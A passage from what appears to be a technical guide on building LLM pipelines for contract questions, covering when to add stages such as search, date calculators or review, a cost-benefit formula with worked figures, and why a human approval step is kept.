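A designer can start with the simplest system and add a stage only in response to an observed error.

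1. Run the direct prompt on a current reasoning model, with the full contract and the same tools the pipeline would have, using the test questions described earlier.
2. Read the wrong answers and find the first error in each.
3. Add one stage that addresses the commonest error.
4. Compare the new version with the old one at equal cost, and remove the stage if it doesn't help.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model changes, including versions with each existing stage removed.

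The right remedy depends on the type of error. If the direct prompt gets 40 of 400 contract questions wrong, and 24 of those errors begin with an overlooked passage, a search stage could correct up to 24 answers. A better date calculation could correct only the few that begin with a wrong date.

| First error | Stage to add |
|---|---|
| The model never read the decisive passage | A search that the program always runs |
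| The model read the passage but didn't apply it | A separate question about what the passage governs |
| The model miscounted the days | A date calculator |
| The model misread the clause in every sample | Review by a lawyer, or by a different model that passes a test on such clauses |

Whether a stage is worth its cost depends on the model. Let w₀ and w₁ be the shares of wrong answers without and with the stage, and r₀ and r₁ the shares of right answers. Let H be the harm of a wrong answer and G the value of a right one, both compared with "not known", and c the cost of the stage per question, including delay. The stage is worth keeping if

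(w₀ − w₁)H − (r₀ − r₁)G > c

Suppose a wrong answer costs $450 (H), a right answer is worth $50 (G) and a checking stage costs $2 per question (c). With an older model, the stage cuts wrong answers from 10% to 4% and right ones from 90% to 88%, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer. The benefit is 0.06 × 450 − 0.02 × 50 = $26 per question, so the stage is worth keeping. With a newer model, it cuts wrong answers from 2% to 1.5% and right ones from 98% to 97%. The benefit is now $1.75, less than the stage costs. On 400 questions, however, the drop in wrong answers is only two errors, too few to measure reliably.

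A new model can also make a stage more necessary. Anthropic reports that, when answering factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A pipeline that relied on the older model to return "not known" would pass more errors to its later stages after the upgrade. The approval step before the letter goes out should stay whatever the test shows, because a few hundred questions without a failure can't rule out a rare failure.
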